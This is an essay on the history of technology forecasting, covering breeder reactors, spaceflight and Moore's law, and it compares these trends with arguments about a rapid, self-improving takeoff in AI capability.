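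In April 1944, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and others met in Chicago and discussed how to light cities with fission. Uranium then seemed so scarce that there might not be enough even for many bombs. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) quotes Fermi's 1945 remark that the first country with a breeder reactor would have "a great competitive advantage in atomic energy".

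A breeder reactor's doubling time is how long it takes to produce enough surplus fuel to start a second reactor of the same kind. If this is ten years and each new reactor starts as soon as its fuel is ready, one reactor becomes two after ten years, four after twenty, eight after thirty and sixteen after forty. In theory, a fleet with doubling time *T* can produce the fuel for its own exponential growth, increasing by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years.

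The AEC's engineers at first expected slower growth. In 1962 they estimated that early breeders would add only 3 or 4 per cent to their stock of fuel each year. If the extra fuel went into new breeders, the fleet could double every 18 to 23 years and grow three- to fivefold in forty years. Energy use, growing at the 6 per cent a year the AEC assumed, would grow tenfold in that time. Breeders would therefore need plutonium from ordinary reactors for a long time.

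The later projections depended much more on this outside supply. Goodman and Krymm assumed 43 gigawatts of fast breeders in 1990 and 856 in 2000, not counting the communist countries. That is a doubling every 2.3 years, which no breeder could have managed on its own surplus. In 2000, Nuclear Engineering International counted two fast reactors, France's Phénix and Russia's BN-600. Their combined capacity was 0.85 gigawatts, a thousandth of the forecast, which had not included the Russian reactor.

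### Why the loop did not take off

The physics behind the forecasts was right. Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, in Idaho, powered four light bulbs in December 1951, and in June 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the reactor had bred plutonium. No later discovery has undermined that result.

The case for building more breeder reactors failed. In *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) identify four assumptions behind the breeder programmes and judge all of them wrong: that uranium was scarce, that breeders would soon compete on cost with ordinary water-cooled reactors, that they could be as safe and reliable, and that governments could manage the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet and Russian programme, did not share the pessimism about the future of breeders.

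Cheap uranium did the most to weaken the case for breeder reactors, because their purpose was to save uranium. At $130 a kilogram, a price the market has rarely exceeded, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. The 2010 volume puts the extra cost of building a breeder, on favourable assumptions, at about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a breeder that eliminated spending on uranium would therefore cost more than a conventional reactor unless uranium rose to more than four times that price, before counting the cost of extracting plutonium from used fuel.

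Forecasts of uranium scarcity were partly self-defeating, because people's responses to them helped to make uranium cheap. Buyers in the 1970s expected an enormous expansion of nuclear power, so they built stockpiles and pushed up the price. When the expansion didn't come, this left a glut, which owners sold off over the following decades, and many mines closed.

Breeders also used a coolant that was difficult to handle. Breeding plutonium works best with fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so designers used liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. Admiral Hyman Rickover tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine and decided in 1956 to replace it, calling such machines "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. Fermi 1, a commercial breeder near Detroit, suffered a partial meltdown in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of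 sodium. Repairs took about four years, and then a sodium explosion delayed the restart. In 1971 the plant produced 3.4 per cent of what it could have produced at full power.

Politics also helped and hindered the breeder reactor. In 1971, President Nixon made building a successful demonstration breeder by 1980 the top priority of his energy programme. But because plutonium can also be used in bombs, President Carter tried in 1977 to cancel the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. Congress ended the project in 1983. Cochran and colleagues argue that the programme ended less because of safety than because of worries about weapons and a growing belief that the country would not need breeders for decades. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so breeders were not urgent.

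Work has continued elsewhere. India's prototype breeder was due in 2010, and the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* still lists it among the reactors under construction.

### Did reactors get dearer with practice?

Many forecasters assume that a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it. Arnulf Grubler tested this assumption in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) by reconstructing what France had paid for its reactors. France had the best record of building them, with a single state-owned utility that built quickly to a few standard designs. Even so, Grubler estimated that the last reactors cost about three times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. He called this rise in costs "negative learning".

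Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus replied in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that researchers had generalised from France and the United States. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, and Grubler and two colleagues objected in 2017 that this hides much of the real expense. The omission matters most where construction is slow. But the objection doesn't establish that costs always rise, and Grubler's French figures show that they don't always fall. How much builders learn seems to depend on who they are and what rules they work under.

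### The first atomic pile as a model for AI

Writers on AI have been more interested in the chain reaction than in the nuclear power industry it made possible. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the first reactor to explain an intelligence explosion. Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer until, on 2 December 1942, the pile sustained a chain reaction.

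Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total (1 divided by 0.0006) before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the value Yudkowsky gives for Fermi's pile, the reaction doubles about every 1,155 generations, which took about two minutes in the pile, and keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky argues that it likewise makes a huge difference whether one self-improvement by an AI leads, on average, to slightly fewer or slightly more than one further improvement. He adds that the years physicists spent getting to the pile are no guide to how fast neutrons multiply inside it, and that the pace of AI research so far may be an equally poor guide to the pace of a self-improving AI.

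The pile illustrates a threshold well, because its behaviour changed abruptly even though each layer was much like the last. Anyone who argues that AI can't take off suddenly because progress has been gradual has to explain why the pile is a bad comparison.

The pile can't show that AI research has such a threshold, or which side of it we are on. Fermi's team could predict roughly when *k* would pass 1 by measuring how the neutron count rose as they added layers. The equivalent for research would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, but defining that number does not tell us its value. It could also fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, which is the same worry as with Good's fifth step.

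Even in reactors, *k* changes as the reaction proceeds, and whether it rises or falls depends on the design. In Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, a rise in power made the reaction stronger, and nearly half the core melted during a 1955 test of this instability. Later experiments in Arkansas confirmed that heat weakens the reaction with a different fuel, made of metal oxides. Someone who knew only that both reactors ran on chain reactions could not have predicted in which one heat would weaken the reaction.

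Nuclear power had two feedback loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, neutrons multiplied within seconds or minutes under conditions that engineers controlled, and this worked as predicted. In the outer loop, breeder reactors were supposed to multiply over decades by producing plutonium to fuel more reactors. Each round of that loop also needed a buyer, a building site, a licence and a reason to prefer plutonium to cheap uranium. No reactor could produce these, and the loop stalled without them. A feedback loop can therefore be real, well understood and demonstrated in a working machine, and still depend on conditions outside it.

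The best objection to applying this history to AI is that reactors did not design reactors. A breeder reactor supplied fuel for the next one, but fuel turned out not to be scarce, and more of it would not have helped to stop sodium leaks. AI systems that do AI research would supply the design work itself, and could look for ways around whatever was holding them back, including high costs.

That large difference weakens the comparison where the obstacles were technical. Tireless machine engineers might well have built a cheaper, safer breeder reactor. But they could also have improved the water-cooled reactors it competed with, and they could not have made uranium scarce or given Congress a reason to want more plutonium.

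## Forecasts for spaceflight, 1950 to today

Some of the boldest forecasts of space travel came from a graph of how fast people had travelled in the past, a simpler source than the counts of reactors and tonnes of uranium available to nuclear forecasters.

### The speed curve

The American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961), in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, explained how to chart the top speed of human travel over time. In 30,000 BC, people could walk at 4 miles an hour and run at 10. Horses took them to 30, ships to 40 and trains, by 1905, to 128. Aeroplanes started at 30 miles an hour in 1903 and reached twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off near a practical limit, but a new kind always took over, so the record kept rising, and rose faster each time.

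The science fiction writer Cambias (2013), in *Predicting The Future*, thinks that forecasters who used such graphs picked the wrong curve. Someone in 1950 could have concluded from the record that people would travel faster than light by 2000, when travel speed was actually following an S-curve that was about to flatten. Stine could answer that his graph already contained several S-curves, and that a new one had always followed. But half a dozen vehicles is a small sample, and the earlier curves did not guarantee another.

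Stine then asked what type of growth this was. Exponential growth makes a straight line when speed is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because equal distances up the page represent equal multiplications. His curve still bent upwards, even when he also plotted time on a logarithmic scale running backwards. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". But a backwards logarithmic scale counts the years remaining until a chosen date, and Stine doesn't say which date he chose. Hyperbolic growth that makes a straight line on such a plot becomes infinite on exactly that date. His forecast therefore depends partly on his choice of scale, much as Henry Adams's depended on his habit of counting in years.

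Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he took the graph as proof that somebody would find a way. He told science fiction writers to get busy, because "something's going to happen damned soon to keep the speed curve rising". Stine was treating the curve as what Popper called an absolute trend, expecting it to produce new inventions even though it was itself the result of earlier ones. From similar curves, he predicted that one person would control the energy output of the sun by 1981 and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

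In 1982 the human speed record was about 24,800 miles an hour, which the crew of Apollo 10 had set in 1969 on their way back from the Moon. The writer Damien Broderick (1996) asked Stine about the forecast in *Re: PREDICTION*, and Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

He had some reason to think so in 1961. By his account, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew a speed curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming, and read off it that something would reach orbital speed in late 1957. Sputnik, the first satellite, did so that October. Most forecasters were much slower, as the editor of the anthology that reprinted Stine's article pointed out:

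| Forecast | First person in space | Space station | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970–80 | no date | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | no date |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

*Look*'s second forecast, made sixteen months before President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, was almost exactly right. Anyone who had watched experts underestimate the progress of the 1960s could reasonably have decided to trust the bolder forecasters about the 1980s.

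### Heinlein's four lines

Robert Heinlein, one of the most respected science fiction writers of the time, used a looser graph in his essay "Where To?" (Galaxy Science Fiction, 1952). Its single line, the "curve of human achievement", combined power use, travel speed, the number of scientists, advances in mathematics and several other things, so it couldn't have a unit. Heinlein drew four ways of extending the line: flat, slowing down, continuing at the present slope, or getting ever steeper. He insisted on the fourth because he saw "no reason, mathematical, scientific, or historical" to expect any of the others. Malthus's reply to Condorcet, that a limit may exist even if nobody can state it, also applies here. Each thing Heinlein combined might have a different limit.

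Heinlein's curve also depended on its starting point. Observational Epidemiology's *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018) points out that his graph begins in 1900, just after a burst of invention that would not have fit the curve. The blog attributes the mood of the 1950s to several steep S-curves that happened to cluster after the war, which people at the time mistook for a single exponential.

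Heinlein predicted that by 2000 people would have explored the Solar System and begun building the first ship to another star. By then twelve people had walked on the Moon, the last in 1972, and robots had visited every planet except Pluto. Some of his other predictions on the same list were right, including a telephone small enough for a handbag.

Heinlein's essay also contains a better forecast of spaceflight than his curve. Interplanetary travel, he wrote, is "yours when you pay for it". *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (Wright, 2007) quotes his later postscripts to the essay. In 1966 Heinlein still expected cheap space travel by the end of the century. In 1980 he wrote that Apollo had "come and gone" and that the American programme would probably keep dwindling.

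### Time, money and authority

The engineer Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile and then worked for the US Army, made his forecasts conditional on funding from the start. Between 1952 and 1954, he and others described a space programme in the magazine *Collier's*, with a giant ferry rocket, a space station and expeditions to the Moon. Centauri Dreams' *Collier's* (2012) quotes the magazine's claim that the engineers needed only "time (about ten years), money and authority". Gizmodo's *The Great 1952 Space Program* gives the price as $4 billion.

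A 1952 *Time* cover story reported that some scientists suspected von Braun of being a "wild propagandist". Spaceflight enthusiasts liked to compare their time to the years just before Columbus sailed. *Time* criticized the comparison because Columbus already had ships that could cross the ocean.

The ten-year estimate held up fairly well. Money and authority came in 1961, and Americans landed on the Moon eight years later. The cost estimate was too low, since Apollo cost about $25 billion without the station or the reusable ferry. The *Collier's* forecast may also have been self-fulfilling, coming true partly because people acted on it. The University of Oregon's *Crossing the Last Frontier*, a catalogue note on the first article, credits the series with winning early public support, partly by stressing the military advantages of space. Soviet successes probably did more to win that support.

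In 1954, Wernher von Braun wrote in *Collier's* that people would certainly go to Mars, but that it would take "a century or more" because nobody knew how bodies and minds would stand the journey, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wernher von Braun's Martian Chronicles*. In 1969, after the first Moon landing, he presented a plan to land on Mars in 1982.

That plan went to the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew. President Nixon had asked the group what NASA should do next. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within fifteen years, with a mission leaving as early as 1981. Cheaper schedules delayed the launch to the mid-1980s or set no date, and every schedule included a space station and a reusable shuttle. The committee rejected the fastest schedule as unaffordable. The more ambitious of the remaining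 options required NASA's budget to rise from $4 billion to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980.

Nixon approved only the Shuttle. Nobody has been to Mars, and nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than fifty years after December 1972. In April 2026, four astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission flew round the Moon without landing.

### The Shuttle's missing flights

The Space Shuttle was supposed to make spaceflight cheap by bringing most of the vehicle back for reuse, and expectations in 1969 and 1970 were very high. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, quotes an adviser who thought the average citizen would be able to afford a trip to the Moon in the coming decade. Max Hunter of Lockheed calculated that 95 flights a year would bring the cost down to about $350,000 per flight.

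NASA's official figures were more cautious but had the same structure. Developing and buying the Shuttle would cost about $8.1 billion in 1971 dollars however often it flew. That is $14 million a flight if spread over 581 flights, or $60 million if spread over 135. A low cost per flight therefore required many flights, which in turn required customers whom only a low cost would attract.

Congress's auditors noticed how much the Shuttle's projected saving depended on the number of flights. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) reports that NASA had raised its planning figure from 440 to 581 flights by 1990. While GAO was checking that figure, NASA raised it again, to 779 by 1991, and the projected saving over existing rockets grew from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. GAO thought the number of flights was perhaps more uncertain than the cost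 of the vehicles. NASA replied that its case for the Shuttle was "in the first instance" not about economics.

By the end of 1990 the Shuttle had flown 38 times, about a fifteenth of the 581. It never flew more than nine times in a year, and it retired in 2011 after 135 missions in thirty years. In 1972 NASA had said that a flight would cost about $10.5 million, excluding development, or roughly $55 million in 2010 prices. The whole programme cost about $1.5 billion a flight in 2010 prices, and the inclusion of development explains only part of the difference.

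NASA had also assumed that it would lose no more than one vehicle in the first 1,000 flights. GAO applied the loss rates of other aircraft to 581 flights and found that NASA might lose one or two orbiters at the rate for airliners, or about twelve at the rate for the F-111, a military jet. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, and fourteen people died. At that rate, it would have lost eight or nine in 581 flights.

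Budget limits led NASA to choose a Shuttle design that cost less to develop but more to fly. In May 1971, according to Heppenheimer, the White House budget office proposed to hold NASA to $3.2 billion a year, and NASA responded by limiting Shuttle spending to $1 billion a year. It gave up the fully reusable design for one that threw away a huge fuel tank on every flight.

### Did the money stop, or did the technology?

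On one account, the rise of spaceflight was a political effort, and it ended when the politicians had what they wanted. NASA's share of federal spending fits this well:

| Year | 1960 | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

NASA's share of the federal budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing. By the Space Task Group's figures, the workforce had already fallen from 420,000 people to about 190,000 when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. Spaceflight History's *MSSR as MEM (1967-1968)* reports that even before a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, neither President Johnson's administration nor Congress supported ambitious plans for after Apollo. If technical limits had stopped progress, engineering failures should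 have preceded the cuts, but the cuts came first, while the rockets were still improving. The Space Task Group observed that the race with the Soviet Union was won and that the public frustration over Soviet achievements that had helped Apollo win acceptance in 1961 was gone.

The rival account is that the trend ran into physical and economic limits. A rocket has to carry its propellant, and it burns propellant to lift propellant. The rocket equation expresses this as

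Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. A good kerosene engine has an exhaust speed of about 3.5. The rocket must then weigh almost fifteen times as much full as empty. For twice the change in speed the ratio is fifteen times larger again, over 200, and for three times it is over 3,000. Dropping empty stages on the way up helps a great deal, but each extra kilometre a second still multiplies the mass.

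This invalidates Stine's curve, and it was in print before the first aeroplane flew. The physicist John Platt saw the consequence in *The Step to Man* (1965), four years before the Moon landing. He asked how long travel could keep accelerating and answered that "it is finished". Beyond about 17,000 miles an hour a traveller is in orbit, and cutting a journey round the world from a day to an hour would change life much less than the railway had. Platt thought that people might reach a level of access to the Solar System within ten or twenty years and remain at that level for centuries. Airliners today fly at about the speed they did when he wrote.

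But the equation was the same in 1961 as in 1971, so it can't explain why crewed exploration stopped when it did, and it didn't rule out Mars. There are other reasons for some doubt about the Space Task Group's confidence. Much of its information came from NASA, and the longest spaceflight at the time had lasted fourteen days, whereas a trip to Mars would take 500 to 600. Even with full funding, the 1981 date might well have slipped.

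The two accounts are compatible once we consider price. Physics made spaceflight expensive, and only a government in a race would pay enough to send people to the Moon. When the race ended, the price was still too high for anyone else to take over. Communications satellites kept flying because they earned money.

### The return of cheap rockets

In December 2015 the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket after it had helped put satellites into orbit, and in 2017 the company flew a used first stage. Rockets worldwide made about 140 attempts to reach orbit in 1967, fewer than 60 a year in the mid-2000s, 87 in 2015, more than 250 in 2024 and more than 300 in 2025. Falcon rockets alone flew 134 times in 2024, nearly as many times as the Shuttle flew in its whole career.

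Launch prices also fell. The Shuttle could carry about 27,500 kilograms to low orbit at $1.5 billion a flight, or some $55,000 a kilogram. A Falcon 9 that lands its first stage carries about 17,500 kilograms for a list price of around $70 million, or $4,000 a kilogram. The Shuttle also carried a crew, but that explains only a little of the thirteenfold difference.

The Shuttle's planners were right that reuse and frequent flights could make launches cheap, but they were wrong about which vehicle would do it, when, and who would buy the flights. Most Falcon launches carry satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, so the company supplies much of its own demand. NASA contracts also kept SpaceX in business in its early years.

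The rise in launches and mass in orbit after 2015 is better described as a new trend than as the old one arriving forty years late. It was caused by private investment, automatic landing and satellite internet, and the old forecasters had correctly identified some of these causes. But the measures that Stine and von Braun cared about have hardly moved. People travel no faster than they did in 1969, and no one has landed on another world since 1972. Counting the recent growth as the old trend delayed would also make the forecasts impossible to refute, since a forecast that allows for any delay can never fail.

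### Rockets and AI

AI forecasts likewise depend on a sponsor's continued funding, at least for now, because better models need larger data centres. Good worried about funding for the first ultraintelligent machine, but not for what came after it. Apollo suggests that later funding is also uncertain, because the programme's complete success removed the reason to continue it.

The choice of measure also matters, as Walsh observed about growth in intelligence. Spaceflight appears to have stalled in 1969 if progress is measured by speed, but it appears to be booming if progress is measured by the number of launches.

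Unlike Apollo, AI has customers. A company that sells what it builds can outlast a government's loss of interest, as satellite operators did, though its revenue can also fall short of expectations. The larger difference is that AI systems might do AI research, whereas neither rockets nor reactors could design their successors. If AI systems do enough of this research, progress could continue with much less spending on human researchers, although it would still need chips and electricity.

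Sceptics can't simply assume that other trends will end as the speed curve did, either. In the article where he was right about travel, Platt also expected computing power to grow more slowly soon, because signals inside a machine can't travel faster than light. The limit was real, but designers worked around it by making the parts smaller and running many of them at once.

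## Forecasts for computing, 1957–2020

Platt predicted a slowdown in computing, but in April of the year his book appeared, Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. With one correction to the rate, Moore's prediction roughly held for more than half a century, a record no other famous technological forecast has matched. People call it Moore's law, and Kurzweil and others later used it as a template for technology in general.

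### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was mainly interested in cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip is so crowded that too many chips come out faulty. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore saw "no reason to believe" that this rate of increase would "not remain nearly constant" for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components per chip in 1975.

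According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964. But he also checked whether the line could continue. Manufacturers could already make components small enough to fit a quarter of a million on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also considered heat and faulty chips, and found that neither was a fundamental obstacle. "Only the engineering effort is needed", he wrote of reducing the faults. Popper asked forecasters for this kind of reasoning. Stine couldn't supply it, because he had no idea how his speed curve would keep rising.

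Moore's line stood at about 64 components per chip in 1965, and his forecast of ten doublings in ten years implied 65,536 by 1975. The newest chip on his graph in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) was a memory that stored 16,384 bits. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings by 1975, which gives 32,768 components, or two for each bit on that chip. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, over a decade in which the actual number rose about 500-fold. The nuclear forecasts for 2000, by comparison, were wrong by a factor of seven to fifteen.

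Moore then asked where the growth had come from. Since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. He put the full increase at about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 for cleverer design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. (He took the 65,000 from the doubling rule. With one doubling fewer, the factor for design would be about 50.)

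Little room was left for cleverer design, since components now covered nearly the whole surface of the chip. Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. That figure is consistent with 640-fold growth in sixteen years, which is a doubling every 21 months. He also expected chips with several million components within ten years. The one-megabit memories that went into mass production around 1985 had about two million.

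The two-year rate also fits a much longer period. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years until 2020 gives 55 billion, and the A100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020 for AI, has 54 billion. This close match depends on choosing a very large chip. The A100 is about seventy times the size of the 1971 chip, and transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. Apple's M1, a laptop processor from the same year as the A100, has 16 billion transistors.

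### Why smaller was better

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If they divide both by 1.4, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Each transistor switches 1.4 times as fast but uses half the power, so the chip runs no hotter than before.

As transistors shrank, they also became faster and used less power, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. This explains much of why chips improved more than rockets did. Manufacturers who paid to make transistors smaller got the other two gains as well, and customers bought new computers to have them. Rocket engineers, by contrast, had to multiply the mass they launched for each extra kilometre per second.

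Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leak gets worse as the voltage falls, so designers had to stop lowering it. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, had risen from 2 million in 1974 to 3.8 billion in 2004. The fastest desktop processors of 2020 reached about 5 billion. Transistor counts, which had risen alongside clock speed for thirty years, kept climbing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Anyone who measured progress by clock speed would have seen the S-curve that Modis expects everywhere.

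### The price of each doubling

Making transistors smaller also required more expensive factories. A new chip factory cost about $14 million in the mid-1960s, $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s and more than $15 billion by 2020. Growing sales helped pay for these factories, but fewer and fewer companies could afford them. By 2020 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were making the most advanced chips in volume.

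Research also became more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, compared the growth of chip density with the research behind it. They define research productivity as

growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) uses a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year for the number of transistors on a chip, a doubling every two years. It adds up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides the total by the pay of a highly educated worker to estimate how many researchers this spending could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

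The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research counts, and the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues gives several estimates. Counting only work closely related to chips, judged by each company's patents, reduces the fall to 8-fold. A broader count raises it to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending, so this mostly measures Intel's growth. If Moore's law has slowed, the fall is steeper than any of these estimates.

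Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it fell at more than 85 per cent of the companies in a large sample. For the whole American economy, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold.

The history of chips is strong evidence against the premise that progress propels itself. Chips improved steadily for over forty years because the industry increased its number of researchers by nearly 7 per cent a year. If that number had stayed at its 1971 level and productivity had still fallen as it did, the rate of improvement would have slowed to about 2 per cent a year by 2014.

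The fall in chip research productivity is weaker evidence that Good's fifth step fails and the gains fade. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and they say a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. The doubling after 1971 added about 2,300 transistors to a chip, and the one before 2020 added 27 billion. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in chips because research grew so fast and used up the easier ideas. The researchers were also all people, who take decades to raise and train, whereas software can be copied.

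### A forecast that people worked to

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained the forecast's success differently. In a 1992 essay, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), he argued that patterns in technology persist partly because technologists believe they will. On this account, Moore's law is a self-fulfilling forecast. If managers planning a chip for three years ahead believe that rivals will have doubled their transistor counts by then, they must do the same or lose customers. Doing much better would be very expensive, and the equipment wouldn't be ready, because its makers are working to the same schedule. So companies aim for the forecast rate, and most come close to it. For MacKenzie, the trend therefore reflects the companies' expectations as well as the properties of silicon.

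From 1992, American chip companies set down these expectations in a published roadmap that listed the target transistor size for each of the next fifteen years and the unsolved problems. The roadmap later became international, and its last edition came out in 2016.

The historian Cyrus Mody describes the institutions behind this in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017). He, too, considers Moore's law more a self-fulfilling prophecy than a prediction, and he argues that the needs of the chip industry reshaped American science. Universities such as Stanford turned towards commercial work, and companies formed consortia to pay for research that none of them would fund alone. From 1987 the Defense Department paid about half the costs of Sematech, a consortium set up because Japanese companies were overtaking American ones. Mody also covers alternatives to silicon that had little success, including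 the superconducting switches that IBM worked on for more than a decade before giving up in 1983. A history that left these out and covered only the technologies that kept Moore's law going would make the mistake Butterfield found in Whig history.

Belief alone can't explain the trend, though. The 2001 edition of the roadmap also forecast clock speeds of more than 10 billion steps a second by 2010. The same companies believed this forecast and had the same reasons to meet it, but heat made it impossible. The number of components on a chip had also doubled several times before Moore published his forecast in 1965. A self-fulfilling forecast needs a goal that people can reach and a reason for them to keep trying. Belief in a forecast can even help make it false, as happened in nuclear power, where buyers who expected uranium to be scarce helped create a glut.

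MacKenzie's argument matters most to anyone extrapolating the trend. If expectations sustain it, it could fail for reasons unrelated to physics, such as a collapse in demand or a loss of investor confidence. The trend is still real, and a forecaster who understood how the industry worked had good grounds for expecting it to continue.

### Ten years to a chess champion

Forecasts of what computers would be able to do were much less accurate. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, his partner in early AI research. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In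 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

None of these predictions came true on time. In 1967 the best chess program played like an ordinary club member. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that several good mathematicians had failed to solve, and AI systems have since gone much further. Computers now write music that many listeners can't tell from human work, though critics still argue about its value. Psychologists use many computer models, but most of their theories are not programs. Simon's forecast for 1985 has still not come true, more than forty years after that date.

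Simon and Newell based their forecasts on a program, the Logic Theorist, rather than on a curve or a theory of history. The program had proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic, and they assumed that more work of the same kind would solve harder problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that early successes on simple problems were little evidence that computers could solve difficult ones. He also thought that good chess depends on a human ability to sense which part of the board matters, and that a computer could not make up for lacking this ability by working through possible moves, because there are far too many.

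Dreyfus was right that the forecasts would miss their dates, but he underestimated what computers could do at chess. Deep Blue searched through possible moves at about 200 million positions a second. That speed came from thirty years of Moore's law, which nobody had formulated when Simon and Newell made their prediction. Simon and Newell were right that a machine could become chess champion but mostly wrong about the method it would use.

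The eventual success of chess machines disproves the strongest form of the charge that the forecasters had a naive faith in progress, which is that they believed in something impossible. It does not make them good forecasters, because anyone who had said "some day" would have been equally right and more honest, and it does not show that their reasons were sound, since the machines succeeded by other means. But it does count against people who treated the missed dates as proof that the goal was a fantasy. In 1975 a critic could fairly say that Simon and Newell had been far too optimistic. To conclude that no machine would ever be chess champion, the critic needed a separate argument, and Dreyfus's turned out to be wrong.

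### Old forecasts, field by field

Surveys and long lists of forecasts are better evidence of whether computing is easier to forecast than other fields. A few famous cases can't show this, because people remember forecasts for being spectacularly right or wrong.

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 experts at RAND and elsewhere about the next fifty years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This prevents the most forceful person from deciding the result. The study had four rounds, about two months apart. For many developments, each expert named the year by which the development would be 50 per cent likely to have happened, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median.

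| Development | Experts' middle date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| Automatic language translation | between 1971 and 1975 | useful from about 2000 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | by 1984 | not yet |
| Power from nuclear fusion | 1986 | not yet |
| Some control over regional weather | 1990 | not yet |
| Repairing hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | first clear successes about 2000 |
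| Machines that score highly on IQ tests | by 2000 | 2020s |
| Landing on Mars | by 2000 | not yet |

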